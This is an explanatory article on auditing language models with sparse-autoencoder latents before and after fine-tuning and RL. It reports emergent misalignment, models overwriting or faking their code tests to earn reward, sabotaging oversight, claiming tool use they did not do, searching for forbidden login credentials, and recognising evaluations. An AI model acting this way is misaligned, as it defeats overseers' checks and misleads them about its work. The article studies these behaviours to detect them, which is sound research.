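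Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar changes in four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, again using SFT. Latents for jailbreaks, sarcasm and manipulation grew, while those for refusal and the assistant's identity shrank. In Gemma 3 27B, steering with one jailbreak latent produced misaligned answers 62 percent of the time, compared with at most 35 percent after fine-tuning. Steering with latents chosen at random from the same list of those with large changes almost never had such an effect.

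They also searched a million web documents for text that activated the harmful latents, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model wrote from the same content did. An auditor therefore can't tell from a feature's presence in the pretrained model which later training data will strengthen it.

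### What happens when the training is RL

Wang and colleagues also ran RL on OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded incorrect answers. The model again became broadly misaligned. The effect was stronger in a version without safety training, but they did not see this difference with SFT. One would expect the difference with on-policy training, because RL can reinforce a bad answer only if the model already gives it occasionally.

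One argument that unwanted traits rest on existing features is that a single reward per answer carries much less information than a written example. If such a weak signal can produce general misalignment, the model may already have had a representation of it. This is plausible, but a long run has many rewards. Ten thousand grades of 0 or 1 can carry up to 10,000 bits, so the argument doesn't rule out a new feature.

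The model's written reasoning also suggests that the unwanted traits draw on what it had already learned. After RL on bad answers, it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona", or named AntiGPT or DAN, two characters from jailbreak prompts. RL with a numerical reward could not have taught it those names. But this evidence comes from the model's words rather than its features, and the paper's SAE comparisons all use models that had learned by SFT.

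The same gap appears in their work on reward hacking, where a model earns reward by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Through RL, an o3-mini model learned to tamper with the tests for its code about 80 percent of the time. It also became more likely to sabotage oversight and to pretend it had used tools it did not have, although it scored zero on the main misalignment test. But the researchers looked for internal changes in a different model, a GPT-4o trained to imitate 6,000 written examples of cheating. This model also scored zero on the main test, but its toxic persona latent was more active than that of a model trained on honest solutions. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) likewise detects cheating from the activations of models that learned it by fine-tuning on examples.

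Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, looked inside models that had learned to cheat through RL. They trained Phi-4-mini-instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on programming problems with GRPO, and let the models overwrite the function that tested their code. No prompt suggested this, but the models tried it in many answers from the first step. These attempts failed because the models' own code could not pass the new tests they wrote. After about ten steps the models mostly tried to solve the problems honestly, with little success. By about step 25 they had returned to cheating, this time replacing the tests with print statements that always succeeded.

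To see which concepts were involved, Wu and Tang wrote pairs of sentences, unrelated to programming, that differed only in whether they described taking an illegitimate shortcut. The average difference in activations gave them a "shortcut" direction:

d = average of (activation on the shortcut sentence − activation on its partner)

The shortcut direction and two others computed the same way, for deception and for awareness of being evaluated, each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with the same direction in the model before RL. As cheating became more common, the models' answers scored higher along the shortcut direction. A random cheating answer scored higher than a random other answer 97 percent of the time (an AUC of 0.97). Directions for verbosity, formality and code style separated the two groups little better than chance.

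So a detector built from the untrained model's concepts would have caught this form of cheating. It is less clear whether RL amplified the shortcut feature, because the scores come from each model's own answers and not from the same text. A cosine of 0.99 on ordinary sentences also doesn't rule out a new direction that is active only in code, such as one for "this test can be overwritten". But both models tried to cheat before RL had rewarded it, so RL had plenty of existing behaviour to strengthen. The GRPO objective that Wu and Tang give has no KL term, so the penalty can't explain why the old directions survived.

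### Snapshots of production models

Developers have begun to publish similar comparisons for the models they sell. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* compares an early post-training snapshot with the final model. The researchers trained an SAE on one post-training snapshot and checked that its reconstruction error stayed stable on other snapshots. They measured how much each latent's average activation changed on several sets of text.

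Latents for fake or suspicious content, fictional content and machine-generated text were among those that strengthened most on scenarios designed to tempt the model into misconduct. The model had also become more likely to remark that it was being tested. In one set of scenarios, the researchers measured the latents only on the prompts, so those remarks can't explain the increase there. Two latents for harmful AI characters weakened, whereas training GPT-4o on bad advice strengthened latents of this kind.

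Steering showed that the model's representations of testing affected its behavior. On 100 of the tempting scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, and more than 80 percent of the time it said that it was in a test. When the researchers subtracted directions related to fiction or testing, the misconduct rate was between 0 and 9 percent, depending on the direction. Subtracting ten random latents left the rate at zero.

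These results don't show that post-training created a feature for recognising tests. Anthropic thinks the model may have been able to recognise them near the start of post-training, and that this recognition later became more salient. The SAE came from a model that had already undergone some post-training, so its latents could date from pretraining, SFT or early RL. The scenarios also closely resembled ones used in training, so the model may have become familiar with them. To date the feature, researchers would need to probe the pretrained model and the snapshot from just before RL.

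The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic published in April 2026, does compare the post-trained model with the pretrained one. The researchers collected transcripts in which the post-trained model had misbehaved, cut each one just before the misconduct, and had both models continue it. The post-trained model cheated on tasks and went beyond its instructions more often than the pretrained model, but it was deceptive or destructive somewhat less often. Because the transcripts came from the post-trained model's own failures, the test was biased toward finding increases, so the decreases are more convincing.

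The researchers then tried to trace these changes to features and mostly could not. Steering with a given feature often had different effects before and after post-training. They also found no clear relationship between how much a feature affected behaviour and how much its activation had changed. Training seems to have changed how later layers use the features, which an auditor who tracks only activation strength would miss.

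A feature's label can also mislead. In one transcript, Claude Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it was not supposed to use. Subtracting the feature labeled as unsafe and risky code made it continue by ordinary means. Adding a moderate amount of the same feature also reduced the searching, because the model refused more often. The feature seems to represent both the risky act and the fact that it is wrong, so a rise in the feature could mean more misconduct or more caution.

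Two online summaries of the card, *White-Box Interpretability* and *Section 4b*, describe how Anthropic used such latents during training. The SAE again came from a post-training snapshot. An automated system sampled transcripts and checked latents for concepts such as reward hacking, deception and distress.

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 traces one unwanted habit directly to RL. The correct answer to a geometry problem was 24, but RL had rewarded the model for writing 48 because the answer key was wrong. The model repeatedly worked out 24 and then wrote 48, adding that it kept doing so by accident. The researchers traced the wrong answer to a "say 48" feature that was already active while the model processed the problem. A model that can write numbers probably had such a feature before RL, in which case RL added a link from this problem to that feature. That link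 might depend on a new feature that recognises the problem, or on a combination of old ones.

Test recognition remains a concern in later models. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, and that the model mentioned being tested much more often than earlier models did. The effects on its behaviour had been modest so far.

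### Differences between finished models

With the dedicated crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model, researchers can search for traits that nobody thought to test for. Anthropic used it on two pairs of open models, one of which was Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Suppressing Qwen's latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and amplifying the latent produced propaganda. In Llama, Anthropic found a latent for American exceptionalism in four of five runs. Amplifying it made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect.

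In the other pair, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, the tool found a latent that controls GPT-OSS's refusal to reproduce copyrighted text. Suppressing the latent made the model try to supply song lyrics, while amplifying it made the model refuse to share a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

These models differ in their pretraining data, architecture and SFT as well as in any RL, and Anthropic notes that the method can't determine where a feature came from. The DeepSeek model also had a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Its developers built that model by training the pretrained Qwen3-8B on reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek model, so both models may have inherited the feature from the pretrained Qwen3-8B. Steering that pretrained model and fitting a probe to it would be a simple test.

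### What an auditor can conclude from a dictionary made before RL

A dictionary from before RL helps find known features that have become more active. In one of Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona latent rose clearly when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared when 25 percent of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75 percent for code. The researchers also ranked latents using only the training data, without the 44 prompts chosen to provoke misconduct. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents were still in the top 100, so an auditor might have noticed them without knowing what to look for.

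An auditor who watched only the toxic persona latent would have missed another problem. GPT-4o became somewhat incoherent and sometimes gave harmful answers after SFT on answers written by people, including harmless ones, but the latent was hardly active.

A large rise also doesn't establish that a feature matters. Vetter and colleagues found no correlation between the size of a latent's change and its effect in steering. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, therefore estimate each latent's effect on a particular answer. If a is the activation on a token, ā the average activation over many texts, d the latent's direction, and g the rate at which the answer's log-loss changes with the activation, the estimate is

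effect ≈ −(g·d) × ((a − ā)·d)

Suppose the activation lies 2 units further along d than average, and each extra unit lowers the log-loss by 0.2. The effect is then 0.4, so resetting the activation to its average along d would make the answer about a third less probable. Ranking latents by this effect yielded more that could steer misalignment than ranking them by change in activation. The researchers expect the advantage to grow when fine-tuning is broader and changes many behaviours at once. This method still considers only latents in the dictionary.

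Anthropic's comparison of Claude snapshots included one method that needs no dictionary. It exaggerates the difference between an older and a newer model's scores for the next token:

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

Suppose training raised the probability of "this is a test" from 1 to 2.7 percent by changing only that score. Setting α = 1 then raises it to about 7 percent. This can reveal a rare change in behaviour even if no SAE has a latent for it, but it doesn't identify the cause.

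It is uncertain how far the existing results carry over to long RL runs. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after brief fine-tuning on a narrow task, and studied a conspicuous bad behaviour they already knew about. They warn that longer training might require crosscoders or other tools. The amount of data is also a practical obstacle. According to a June 2026 update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of latent activations, many of them about syntax or other things irrelevant to safety.

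An auditor should also not assume that a suppressed trait is gone, because later training can bring it back, sometimes even when the new data are harmless.

If a dangerous latent from before RL is more active on the same text after RL, and steering shows that it still affects the trained model's behaviour, the auditor has good reason to investigate. If no listed latent is more active, the auditor can conclude only that they found no such change with this dictionary. To rule out new features, the auditor would need at least a second dictionary, trained on the model after RL using text from the RL tasks, and a search for structure in what the old dictionary fails to reconstruct. No developer's system card discussed here reports that comparison for the snapshots immediately before and after RL.
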